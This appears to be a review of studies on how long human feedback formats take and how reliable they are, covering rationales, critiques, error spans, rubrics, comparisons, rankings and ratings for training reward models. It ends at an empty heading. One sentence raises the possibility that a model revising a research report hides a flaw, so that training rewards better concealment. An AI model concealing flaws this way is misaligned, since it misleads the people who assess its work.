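An annotator who reaches a verdict has usually noticed some reasons for it, so recording them might take little extra time. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) tested this with film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Two of the paper's authors and two paid students classified 50 reviews as positive or negative. For another 50, they also highlighted phrases that supported the verdict.

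Giving only a verdict took between 28 and 104 seconds per review, depending on the annotator. Highlighting phrases as well multiplied the time by 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 for the four annotators, after adjusting for review length. They marked 5 to 11 phrases per review on average, so each phrase added roughly 5 to 13 seconds. Doing both tasks together was still faster than doing them separately, because the annotators read each review only once.

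Zaidan and colleagues then trained a classifier that judged a review by which words it contained. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Their results also allow a rough comparison at equal annotation time, which few studies of formats allow. The first column of times below assumes that highlighting doubles the time a review takes, and the second assumes that it multiplies that time by 4.5. One unit is the time one verdict takes.

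| Training reviews | Reviews with highlighted phrases | Accuracy | Time if highlighting doubles it | Time if highlighting takes 4.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 | 1,600 |

For an annotator who takes twice as long per review when highlighting, reading 800 reviews and highlighting phrases in half of them matches or slightly beats reading 1,600, and takes a quarter less time. (The test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference of 0.7 percentage points is one or two reviews.) For the annotator who takes 4.5 times as long, reading more reviews is the better use of time. If highlighting took almost no time compared with reading, as it might with a 30-page report, the relevant comparison would be between the first two rows, where the phrases add 2.3 points.

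The classifier was far simpler than a modern reward model, and it learned from phrases that one author marked, at a speed Zaidan and colleagues don't report. But marking phrases in half the reviews gave nearly all the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who can't collect detailed labels on everything.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to judge short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a critique of the main fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. On average, the choice took 61.5 seconds, the critique 182.5 and the ideal summary 195.5. The critique took about three times as long as the choice, even though critiques were only about 20 tokens long. The real ratio may be higher, because Scheurer and colleagues excluded times under 20 seconds,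 which probably removed more choices than critiques.

The researchers had a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, use each critique to rewrite the summary five times. The same model picked the rewrite that best followed the critique, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the picks. With 5,000 critiques, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries gave 28.9%, even though those took slightly longer to write than the critiques.

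Scheurer and colleagues used the choices to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 64 summaries from a model without the extra fine-tuning. These summaries beat those of every fine-tuned model. At the average speeds, 5,000 choices take about 85 hours and 5,000 critiques about 250, so the choices led to better summaries with about a third of the annotation time. However, generating 64 summaries for every post gave the choices an advantage unrelated to the labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Combining both kinds of label, by having the reward model pick from 64 summaries by the model trained on critiques, raised the preference rate to 50.8% in a separate evaluation, so the two formats seem to provide partly different information.

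Some of the benefit of the critiques came from the rewriting itself. When the model rewrote a summary without seeing a critique, people preferred the rewrite to the original 59.4% of the time. With the critique, they preferred it 63.9% of the time, and picking the best of five rewrites raised this to 69.1%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were so weak. In a preliminary test that required deleting up to three specified words from a sentence, even the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded less than 40% of the time. Current models follow critiques much more reliably but also correct more faults without help, so the human contribution could be larger or smaller today.

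### Sorting errors into categories

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of marking errors in English-to-German machine translations. In the established method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained specialists mark each error, rate it as minor or major, and assign it a category such as terminology or style. In the new method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), translators or other bilingual speakers mark and rate errors without categorizing them, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100.

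The median time per paragraph was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 for ESA. This suggests that assigning error categories slows annotators down, although different people used the two methods, so some of the difference may be due to the annotators. The experiment doesn't measure how much time marking errors adds, because Kocmi and colleagues had no times for people who gave only a score.

The researchers also replaced parts of some translations with random words to check whether annotators were paying attention. ESA annotators marked 56% of these planted errors, compared with 76% for MQM annotators. But ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, while the scores calculated from MQM labels fell in 78%. Some ESA annotators apparently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the passage.

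If annotators leave bad passages unmarked, a reward model trained on span labels alone could learn that those passages are fine. Kocmi and colleagues found that scores calculated from the errors ESA annotators marked agreed less well with an independent expert evaluation than the annotators' own overall scores did. An expert who marks passages in a research report should also give an overall verdict, which takes seconds.

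How thoroughly annotators work probably affects the time as much as the format does. The independent evaluation also used MQM, but its annotators marked about six times as many errors per passage as the MQM annotators in the timed experiment. The independent evaluation's annotation times are not available.

### Marking passages in long answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes the timing experiment most relevant to research reports. The experiment started with restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each document, such as a request to propose a follow-up experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, then wrote two long answers to each question.

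Four annotators read the question, skimmed the document and read both answers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It lacks depth or useful detail". They then chose the better answer and briefly explained why. On average, they highlighted 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. CH-Wang and colleagues say the difference is small because the plain choice was already difficult, requiring annotators to read everything and think about their reasons. They cite Zaidan and colleagues for the same finding, but in that experiment even the least affected annotator took 58% longer.

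The 9% figure may be unreliable. CH-Wang and colleagues don't explain how they measured the 419 seconds. If the same people made the plain choices in separate sessions, practice could have affected the times, and if other people made them, the two groups may have worked at different speeds. Thirty-six extra seconds per pair also seems too short for the added work of marking about ten passages and ticking about 40 reasons. That is less than 4 seconds per passage, when the annotators of film reviews needed 5 to 13 seconds just to highlight one.

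Even so, an error here would matter little for long reports. At 13 seconds each, ten passages would add just over two minutes, which is about a third of the time a plain choice took in this experiment but only 2% of two hours of reading.

#### From 277 answers to 1,303 pairs

The model that wrote the answers turned the annotators' labels into training data by revising each answer. It received the answer with all its labels and fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from start to finish. For an answer with three disliked passages, it produced a second version with the first passage fixed, a third with two fixed and a fourth with all three fixed. Each version forms a pair with the next, and training treats the later version as the better one. The 277 annotated answers had 1,303 disliked passages, which gave 1,303 pairs.

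CH-Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model directly, mostly with variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the outputs of seven versions of the model on 40 new prompts. The results are given as Elo scores, which use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

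| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and version with the first passage fixed | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
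| A sample of the single-passage steps | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All the single-passage steps | 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) |

The best model leads the plain-choice model by 169 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, though the interval is wide, from 51% to 81%. In 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge on 138 prompts, the lead was larger and more certain, at 253 points, so the best model probably does beat the plain-choice model.

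It's much less clear that the span labels caused the improvement. All the models that learned from rewritten pairs had first been fine-tuned to imitate the finished rewrites, but the plain-choice model had not. This fine-tuning did not improve the score by itself, since the model that received only that training scored 1377, slightly below the original. It could still have made the later training more effective.

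The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model rewrites its answers without human labels. Scheurer and colleagues included one and found that rewriting alone accounted for a large part of the improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that a model could supply the span labels itself, but they had not tried it. Without a condition that uses no human labels, we don't know how much of the 169-point lead is due to the annotators' work.

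#### Why the number of pairs misleads

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure yields 10.4 pairs for every two answers, compared with one from a plain choice, which makes it more than nine times faster per pair. A footnote warns against just counting pairs, and their results support this warning. Training on all 1,303 steps gave only 14 more Elo points than training on 277 of them, a difference well within the margin of error. Ten pairs from the same two answers overlap heavily, whereas ten plain choices between different answers would cover 20 answers.

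The gain from the extra 9% of annotation time should be measured from the plain-choice model's 1465. The footnote's defense of the method cites a rise from 1612 to 1634, but both of those models needed the span labels.

Another weakness was limited agreement between annotators. All four annotated the same 100 items, and their choices agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't indicate real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might have accepted one another's labels if asked. The film review experiment partly supports them, because at least three quarters of each annotator's phrases overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked. However, a developer with only one expert per report couldn't tell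 whether that expert's labels reflected a standard other experts share.

Research reports pose a further obstacle, because editing the text can't fix some of their flaws. A language model can rewrite a vague paragraph in an answer about a restaurant, but someone would have to write new test questions and rerun the evaluation to fix the flaw on page 14 of report A. A model that only edits the text might hide the problem, and training would then reward a better-concealed flaw. Span labels on research reports may still be useful for training a reward model, but using them to generate many pairs this way would work only for faults of writing and reasoning. CH-Wang and colleagues also say they don't know whether the method would improve frontier models, which are far more capable than the one they trained.

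### From minutes of reading to hours

Together, the studies suggest that detailed labels add a fairly similar amount of time whether the text is short or long.

| Study | Simple label | Time for the simple label (seconds) | Detailed label | Extra time (seconds) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Verdict on a film review | 28 to 104 | Verdict and highlighted phrases | 34 to 145 | 58% to 350% |
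| Scheurer and colleagues | Choice between two short summaries | 62 | Critique of one summary | 121 | 197% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choice between two long answers | 419 | Choice, marked passages and reasons | 36 | 9% |

The percentage in the last row is small mainly because reading took so long, as in the earlier calculation with invented times. The evidence is thin because only one study covers slow reading, its baseline is uncertain, and its annotators spent only about seven minutes on a pair of answers.

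Extending the pattern to two hours of reading also requires an assumption about how many passages the expert marks. The annotators of the long answers marked about ten in seven minutes. At the same rate, two hours of reading would produce almost 180 marked passages. Marking them would take 10 minutes at CH-Wang and colleagues' speed and nearly 40 at the slowest speed in the film review experiment. The increase would then be between 9% and 32%, and would not shrink as the reading got longer. If the expert marked only the ten most important passages, the increase would be 2% at most.

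The training results support such a limit. Training on half the highlighted reviews gave nearly all the benefit in one experiment, as did training on about a fifth of the pairs in the other. A limit might work even better in research, where one fatal flaw can matter more than 50 awkward sentences. But nobody has tested whether experts would choose the passages that most improve a reward model.

CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether annotators needed to compare two answers in order to read carefully, or could have annotated just one. The answer could matter more than how long marking takes, because dropping the second of two hour-long reports would halve the reading and save far more time than any change to the labels. It might also lower the quality of the labels, because the clean data in report B could be what makes a reader suspicious of report A.

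None of these studies timed rankings, full rubrics or labels on every step, and none used experts on outputs that take an hour to read. An experiment could fill this gap by randomly assigning experts to feedback formats, giving them the same reports, logging reading and labelling time separately, and training a reward model on an equal number of hours from each format. Logging the time accurately would be difficult. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators took breaks of up to several hours, and Scheurer and colleagues discarded any time above seven minutes. An expert with a 30-page report may stop for lunch or spend 20 minutes away from the screen thinking about the dataset, and a log of clicks would record both as idle time.

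## What essay marking shows about rubrics and comparisons for equal time

None of the timing experiments used a full rubric, but examiners routinely mark essays with rubrics, and education researchers have timed them. Exam boards need marks that a different set of markers would also have given, and they pay for the markers' time, so researchers measure how consistently judges assess whole texts in a given amount of time. This measures accuracy in ordering a fixed set of texts rather than training signal per expert hour, but it lets us test rubrics directly against comparisons.

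In **comparative judgement**, several judges each read a series of pairs of texts and pick the better text in each pair. Often their only instruction is "Choose the better response". Software fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the choices to place every text on one scale of quality, so the judges don't have to cover every possible pair. A harsh judge can't lower the scores, because each choice has exactly one winner.

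Researchers express the consistency of the resulting scores as a reliability between 0 and 1:

reliability = T / (T + E)

T is the variance of the texts' true quality, and E is the variance of the errors in their scores. With a reliability of .80, real differences between texts account for 80% of the variation in scores. For rubric marks, researchers usually estimate E from how much judges differ on the same text, and call the resulting reliability an intraclass correlation. For comparative judgement, they estimate E from the uncertainty in each text's Bradley-Terry score, and call the resulting reliability **scale separation reliability**.

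A single comparison adds little to reliability. *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking* (Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2017), a Dutch paper on assessing texts with rubrics or comparisons, cites a meta-analysis of 49 sets of comparisons. On average, a text had to appear in 12 comparisons to reach a reliability of .70 and in 17 to reach .80.

### Three contests

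Coertjens and colleagues used 35 essays, each about half a page long, in which Flemish pupils aged 16 and 17 argued about whether school is stressful. The researchers randomly assigned 58 language teachers, teacher trainers and trainee teachers to one of two marking formats. Eighteen of them scored essays from 1 to 5 on each of 20 criteria, which ranged from the title to the relevance of the arguments. The other 40 compared essays in random pairs.

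The average judge took 7 minutes 8 seconds to mark the first essay with the rubric. Comparing took 1 minute 17 seconds per essay, or about two and a half minutes per pair. Both groups sped up with practice, so the researchers based their calculations on each judge's fifth judgement, which took 5 minutes 47 seconds per essay with the rubric and 1 minute 4 seconds when comparing.

| Minutes per essay | Rubric markings | Reliability | Comparisons per essay | Reliability |
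|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 1 | about .5 | 5 | .29 |
| 11 to 12 | 2 | .67 | 10 | .69 |
| 17 to 18 | 3 | .77 | 17 | .80 |
| 21 to 23 | 4 | .81 | 20 | .84 |
| 26 to 29 | 5 | .85 | 25 | .87 |

The figure for a single rubric marking follows from the others by the Spearman-Brown formula. If one marker's scores have reliability r, the average of k markers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

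With only five or six minutes per essay, one rubric marking looks much better than five comparisons. From about 11 minutes per essay, the two formats perform almost equally well.

The researchers weren't sure the two kinds of reliability were comparable, so they also measured how much the order of the essays changed with each extra round of judging. The formats were nearly equal by this measure too, with the last two orders correlating at .90 for the rubric and .92 for comparisons. But this is a weak test because the last two orders share most of their data, and the average of five marks has to resemble the average of the first four.

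The second study, *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices* by Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues, used 22 self-reflections in which medical students wrote about an experience from their hospital training. Two experienced raters had marked each text with a rubric, and the average of their marks had a reliability of .56. Eight raters then compared the texts, and after seven comparisons per text the reliability was .55. The two rubric markings took about 24 minutes per text, and the comparisons took 22.

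The two methods look about equal on those figures, but comparisons may take less time than rubrics when the target reliability is higher. Three more comparisons per text raised the reliability to .70, for a total of 28 minutes. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the rubric would need four raters and 48 minutes to reach .70. However, the rubric times are only a course administrator's estimate of 12 minutes per marking, while software timed the comparisons.

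In the third test, the same six raters judged the same 12 texts in both formats. After equal time, reliability was .84 with comparisons and .30 with a rubric. With so few texts and raters, one unusual text or rater could change the result a lot. The raters also already knew the texts when they used the second format, which gave that format an advantage.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from using different reliability statistics. Inter-rater reliability can describe either one rater or the average of a whole panel, while scale separation reliability always describes the combined scale. If the .30 in the 12-text experiment is for one rater, the average of all six would have a reliability of about .72, and comparisons would still be more reliable, but by a much smaller margin.

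The length of the rubric matters too, because twenty criteria take a long time to apply to half a page of writing. Coertjens and colleagues describe an earlier study by McMahon and Jones in which one judge marked 154 sets of short chemistry answers against a brief rubric in 3 hours. Five judges who compared the same answers needed about 14 hours to reach a reliability of .87. Marking every set twice with the rubric would take about 6 hours, still less than half as long as comparing. But nobody calculated the reliability of the rubric marks, so the study doesn't show which format was more efficient.

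These times exclude preparation. The Flemish experiment used a rubric that earlier researchers had validated, and neither group of judges received training. Anyone who needs a new rubric for every task would have to add the time it takes to write one. Comparative judgement also requires extra work when users need grades, because the scale shows which texts are better but not which are good enough. Raters in the self-reflection experiment considered the extra work of setting a pass mark a clear disadvantage.

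Judges also differ widely in speed. In a study by Pollitt that Coertjens and colleagues review, 54 judges compared pairs of portfolios, each containing two texts by one pupil. The fastest judge averaged 1 minute 30 seconds per comparison and the slowest 9 minutes, but speed was unrelated to the quality of the judgements. Two slow readers on a small panel could therefore make either format look inefficient.

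Finally, reliability depends on the texts as well as on the judges. Suppose true quality has a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, so the reliability is .80. In a second set of texts, where true quality has a variance of only 1, the reliability falls to .50 even though the judges are just as accurate.

This probably explains why comparative judgement was less reliable on longer texts of similar quality. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* describes an experiment with 48 essays by learners of English, averaging 569 words. All the essays with usable rubric grades were between upper-intermediate and advanced level. Sixty-nine judges, mostly with a master's degree or a doctorate, made 649 comparisons. The essays needed 18 comparisons each for a reliability of .70 and 25 for .80, and the final reliability was .82. An earlier experiment, with a wide range of ability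 and essays of about 270 words, reached .95 with 20 comparisons per essay.

The design can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar quality. The researchers think similar quality is the more likely cause, because other work has found that judges struggle with close pairs and because a longer text gives a judge more evidence. Either way, the result is relevant to reward models, because developers often compare several outputs from the same AI system, and those outputs may be close in quality.

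A second set of 50 essays, on five topics, was no harder to judge. It reached .80 after 20 comparisons per essay, even though judges often had to compare essays on different topics. All the essays were argumentative, so the result may not extend to comparing an experiment with a literature review.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

In adaptive comparative judgement, software uses the results so far to pair texts that appear similar in quality, which avoids comparisons with an obvious winner. According to Coertjens and colleagues, Pollitt estimated that this reduces the number of comparisons by 40% to 50%. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays this way, with a reported reliability of .97.

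Some of that reliability may be an artifact of adaptive pairing. The simulations in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (Bramley, 2015) showed that such pairing can substantially inflate scale separation reliability, and that even random data can produce values above .8.

Suppose judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. An essay that wins its first comparison is next paired with another winner. If it wins again, the statistical model treats this as a win over a strong opponent and raises its score further. Unlucky essays are paired with other losers, and their scores fall. Because lucky and unlucky essays are rarely compared with each other, there is little evidence that they are equally good. The scores spread out, and the formula counts the spread as real differences in quality.

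Random pairing avoids the problem, and the experiments with 35, 48 and 50 essays all used random or nearly random pairs. Another safeguard is to split the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices, and check how well the scales agree. This check is easier to interpret than scale separation reliability but takes about twice as many comparisons. Developers who pick pairs adaptively would need such a check before citing a high reliability as evidence that their experts agree.

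### Coarser marks and longer rankings

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, compared a wider range of formats. Fifteen experienced examiners judged English essays from an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. They compared pairs of essays in one format and ranked packs of ten in another. In the third, which the researchers call levels-only marking, ten of the examiners used a simplified rubric to give each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy.

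Examiners usually mark each essay in this exam once, using a detailed rubric and choosing an exact mark within each level. This took an average of 8.9 minutes per essay in the real exam, compared with 3.1 minutes for levels-only marking. Comparing a pair of essays took 3.7 minutes, and ranking a pack of ten took 30.6 minutes.

Walland and Benton checked whether consistent scores were also meaningful by correlating them with each student's mark on a similar essay in a different exam. The table shows the results for roughly equal time, plus one row in which comparisons were given twice as much time.

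| Format | Judgements per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric | 1 | 22 | .61 to .73 | .60 to .64 |
| Levels only | 3 | 23 | .84 | .71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 23 | .80 | .58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 18 | .38 | .61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 6 | 27 | .58 | .66 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 46 | .75 | .71 |

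Three quick markings with the simplified rubric took about as long as one detailed marking, and their average predicted the other essay's score significantly better than the detailed marking did. Comparisons needed twice as much time to match that average. The reliabilities are less certain than the correlations because the researchers calculated reliability differently for different formats and took the range for the detailed rubric from earlier research.

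Ranking was far more reliable than comparing pairs for similar time, but its scores predicted the other essay poorly. Even after 57 hours of ranking, with reliability at .92, the correlation with the other essay was only .64. The sample may explain part of this, because each format had its own 150 essays and the detailed rubric also predicted worst for the ranking essays. Another possible reason is that the reliability formula treats the connected errors from one misjudged essay in a pack as separate evidence. Ranking, comparing and levels-only marking showed no statistically significant differences in how well they predicted the other essay, so the experiment doesn't prove that ranking is worse.

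### Comparing each text with fixed examples

Judges can also compare texts without reading two new ones each time. In **benchmark rating**, they score each text against the same few examples, which range from poor to excellent. This resembles the star design, but it uses several fixed references instead of one, and judges give a score instead of choosing between two texts.

*Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) tested benchmark rating on 183 texts in which primary school pupils explained to an alien what a school is. The rating scale had five examples, scored 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, with notes on the strengths and weaknesses of each. After half an hour of training, two university students independently rated all 183 texts. Six others received similar training and compared the texts in random pairs. Each student spent about four hours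 judging.

The average of the two benchmark ratings had a reliability of .91, and a single rater's scores had a reliability of .84. The six students who made comparisons reached .82, so one person using benchmarks achieved roughly the same reliability in 4 hours as six people making comparisons did in 24. The two sets of scores correlated at .87, which suggests they measured much the same quality. Another six students, who made comparisons without any training, reached .79.

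Bouwer and colleagues cite the Flemish experiment and the 12-text one as consistent with their result. But both formats took similar times in the Flemish experiment, and comparisons were far more efficient than a rubric in the 12-text one. Benchmark rating may simply be quicker than both rubrics and comparisons, but its estimate here rests on only two raters, who trained together and may have agreed unusually well. They also gave many texts scores near the middle of the scale, so their ratings separated good texts from very good ones less clearly than the comparisons did.

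The four hours don't include the time it took to choose the benchmarks, which already existed. Example descriptions of a school don't help anyone rate a different kind of text. An AI developer would face the same problem with research, where a new task may need new benchmarks and each one could be a 30-page report. Choosing them would be worth the time only if the task had many outputs to judge or experts could reuse the benchmarks for related tasks.

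Comparisons can also cover separate criteria. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025), judges compared English texts by Austrian pupils. They chose the better text overall and, in separate sessions, the one with better grammar, vocabulary, coherence or fulfilment of the task. Questionnaires and recordings of judges thinking aloud indicated that they mostly considered relevant features in both kinds of comparison. For a long report, asking all the questions after one reading would make more sense.

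### From half a page to 30 pages

The tie between rubrics and comparisons in the Flemish experiment depended on the essays being short. Judges could read and compare an essay in about a minute, so most of the 5 minutes 47 seconds they spent on each rubric marking must have gone on the 20 criteria. They could make about five comparisons in the time it took to mark one essay with the rubric. With a long report, reading takes up most of the time in both formats, so comparisons lose this speed advantage.

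The earlier calculation used invented times of an hour to read a report, 10 minutes to fill in a rubric and 1 minute to choose between two reports. With those times, and if judges were as consistent as they were with the essays, two rubric markings would take 2 hours 20 minutes per report and give a reliability of .67. Ten comparisons would give .69, but would take about 10 hours per report if judges read both reports afresh each time.

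Judges could avoid most of that by remembering what they had read. If two experts each read every report once and compared it with five others, the ten comparisons would take only about 2 hours 5 minutes per report. But those ten choices would be less independent than choices by ten people, since an expert who missed a flaw in a report would probably overrate it in all five comparisons. In the self-reflection experiment, where texts came up repeatedly, raters said that comparisons became quicker once they recognised a text, especially if they had taken notes. They also said that comparing a text with different ones gave them a more nuanced view of it and helped them write better feedback.

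The case for simplified rubrics is also weaker for long reports. Leaving out the exact marks saved examiners almost six minutes per essay, which was enough time for two more markings. If a report takes an hour to read, six minutes is enough for only a tenth of another reading. For long reports, an expert might as well fill in the detailed rubric, provided that the extra marks are accurate enough to be useful.

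An exam board needs a reliable mark for every student, so it has to pay for repeated judgements of the same essay. A developer training a reward model doesn't need an accurate score for each report, because the model can learn from patterns across many of them. A second expert's hour may therefore be better spent on a new report than on one a colleague has already judged. Reaching a reliability of .80 typically takes 17 comparisons per text, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many labels a reward model needs.

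A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from a reliable ranking. If a whole panel prefers more fluent reports, adding judges with the same preference makes the ranking more reliable without correcting that preference.

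## Training experiments with comparisons, rankings and ratings

Unlike studies of essay marking, training experiments test a reward model on outputs that nobody labelled. But most hold the number of labels or outputs constant, and none compares formats at equal hours of human work.

### Thirty-six pairs from nine answers

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The paper on that model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives speed as the reason. A ranking of nine answers implies 36 pairwise results, six times as many as a ranking of four. But OpenAI published no timings and no comparison with labellers who judged separate pairs.

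When the researchers shuffled all the extra pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted the training answers too closely and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model eight times on the same text. The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example and averaging the penalty over them. The model then had to read each answer only once, and its accuracy on validation data improved.

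As Lambert explains, the averaging also stops long rankings from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, instead of the same. If the answers are long reports, neither weighting matches the work, since ranking nine takes 2.25 times as much reading as ranking four. The 36 pairs implied by a ranking of nine will probably teach a reward model less than 36 separate comparisons between 72 reports, which would take eight times as much reading.

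It's still unclear whether rankings work better than separate pairs for the same effort. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports one of the few recent tests, which used a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled pictures of the robot's attempts at a task, either picking the better of two or ranking three, four or five by progress. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the robot, with four queries in each round of training. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, averaged over five runs.

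| Label | Pictures per round | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 8 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of three | 12 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking of four | 16 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of five | 20 | 81% | 54% | 26% |

No format was consistently best, even though a ranking covers five pictures and a choice covers only two. Results varied so much between runs that most of the differences between formats could be due to chance. Katkuri and colleagues tried splitting each ranking into pairs instead of using the full Plackett-Luce formula, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. With one ranking of three per round instead of four, success at opening the drawer fell to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

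The experiment measures effort by the number of queries. This measure suits a model that can take in five pictures at once, but not an expert who has to read five reports. No known experiment from 2026 trains one reward model on rankings and another on pairwise comparisons collected in the same number of human hours.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

The best-matched comparison of ratings and choices comes from NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators then picked the better response, said whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and wrote a justification. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses.

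Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers put the preferences on a scale from −3 to 3 and averaged the three most similar ones. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. The filtering raised agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88, but a rise was almost inevitable because the filter removed the disagreements. With long reports, this method would also waste a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend two hours on a pair that the filter then rejects, six hours of work are lost.

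All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. To learn from ratings, a model predicted the rating, and its penalty was the squared error. To learn from choices, it used the Bradley-Terry penalty in one of three versions. Let g be the preferred response's score minus the other's, let m be the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The penalties are

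plain: −log σ(g)

margin: −log σ(g − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(g).

If annotators call one response "much better" than another (m = 3) and the model scores it only 1 point higher, the plain penalty is 0.31. The margin version requires a wider gap for a stronger preference, so its penalty is 2.13. The scaled version counts the pair three times, so its penalty is 0.94.

The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which has 2,985 tasks with a better and a worse response.

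| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, plain | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength, margin | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then plain choices | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with strength, scaled | 93.7 |
| Written justifications ending in a verdict | 88.1 |
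| The same generative model, trained on the verdict alone | 90.0 |

Training on ratings gave scores 1.5 points higher than training on plain choices, but most of that gap closed once the training made good use of preference strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. Training on ratings first and choices second gave 0.7 points more than ratings alone. A final step raised the score to 94.1 without new labels, by pushing the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

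These differences are small. With about 3,000 tasks, the standard error of a score near 93 is roughly half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between ratings and scaled choices could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the methods also changes with the subject. On mathematics and coding tasks, plain choices scored 97.9 and helpfulness ratings 95.8. When the researchers trained a chatbot directly on the preferences with DPO, including how strong each preference was raised its score on the Arena Hard test only from 52.8 to 52.9.

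The justifications gave the worst results. A model that learned to write the annotators' reasons before its verdict was less accurate than one that learned only the verdict. Using up to three justifications per task instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1. These results don't rule out written feedback in general, because the annotators wrote in whatever form they liked about fewer than 7,000 everyday chatbot tasks.

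The study doesn't report how long each kind of label took, but the annotators gave all of them after reading the same two responses. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically how to split a fixed budget between preferences, priced at 1, and full labels, which include the preference and are priced at ρ. In the earlier example with invented times, choosing between two hour-long reports takes 121 minutes. Filling in a rubric for both as well brings the total to 141, so ρ, measured in time, is about 1.17. An expert who always did both would cover 86% as many pairs in the same time as one who only chose.

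The extra expert time is small enough that there is little reason to collect choices alone. Dong and colleagues prove a related result, that preferences without any full labels can't give a consistent estimate. However, they estimate a population statistic instead of training a reward model, and they treat the full label as the truth, which is more trust than an expert's rubric marks deserve.

### When ratings and choices disagree

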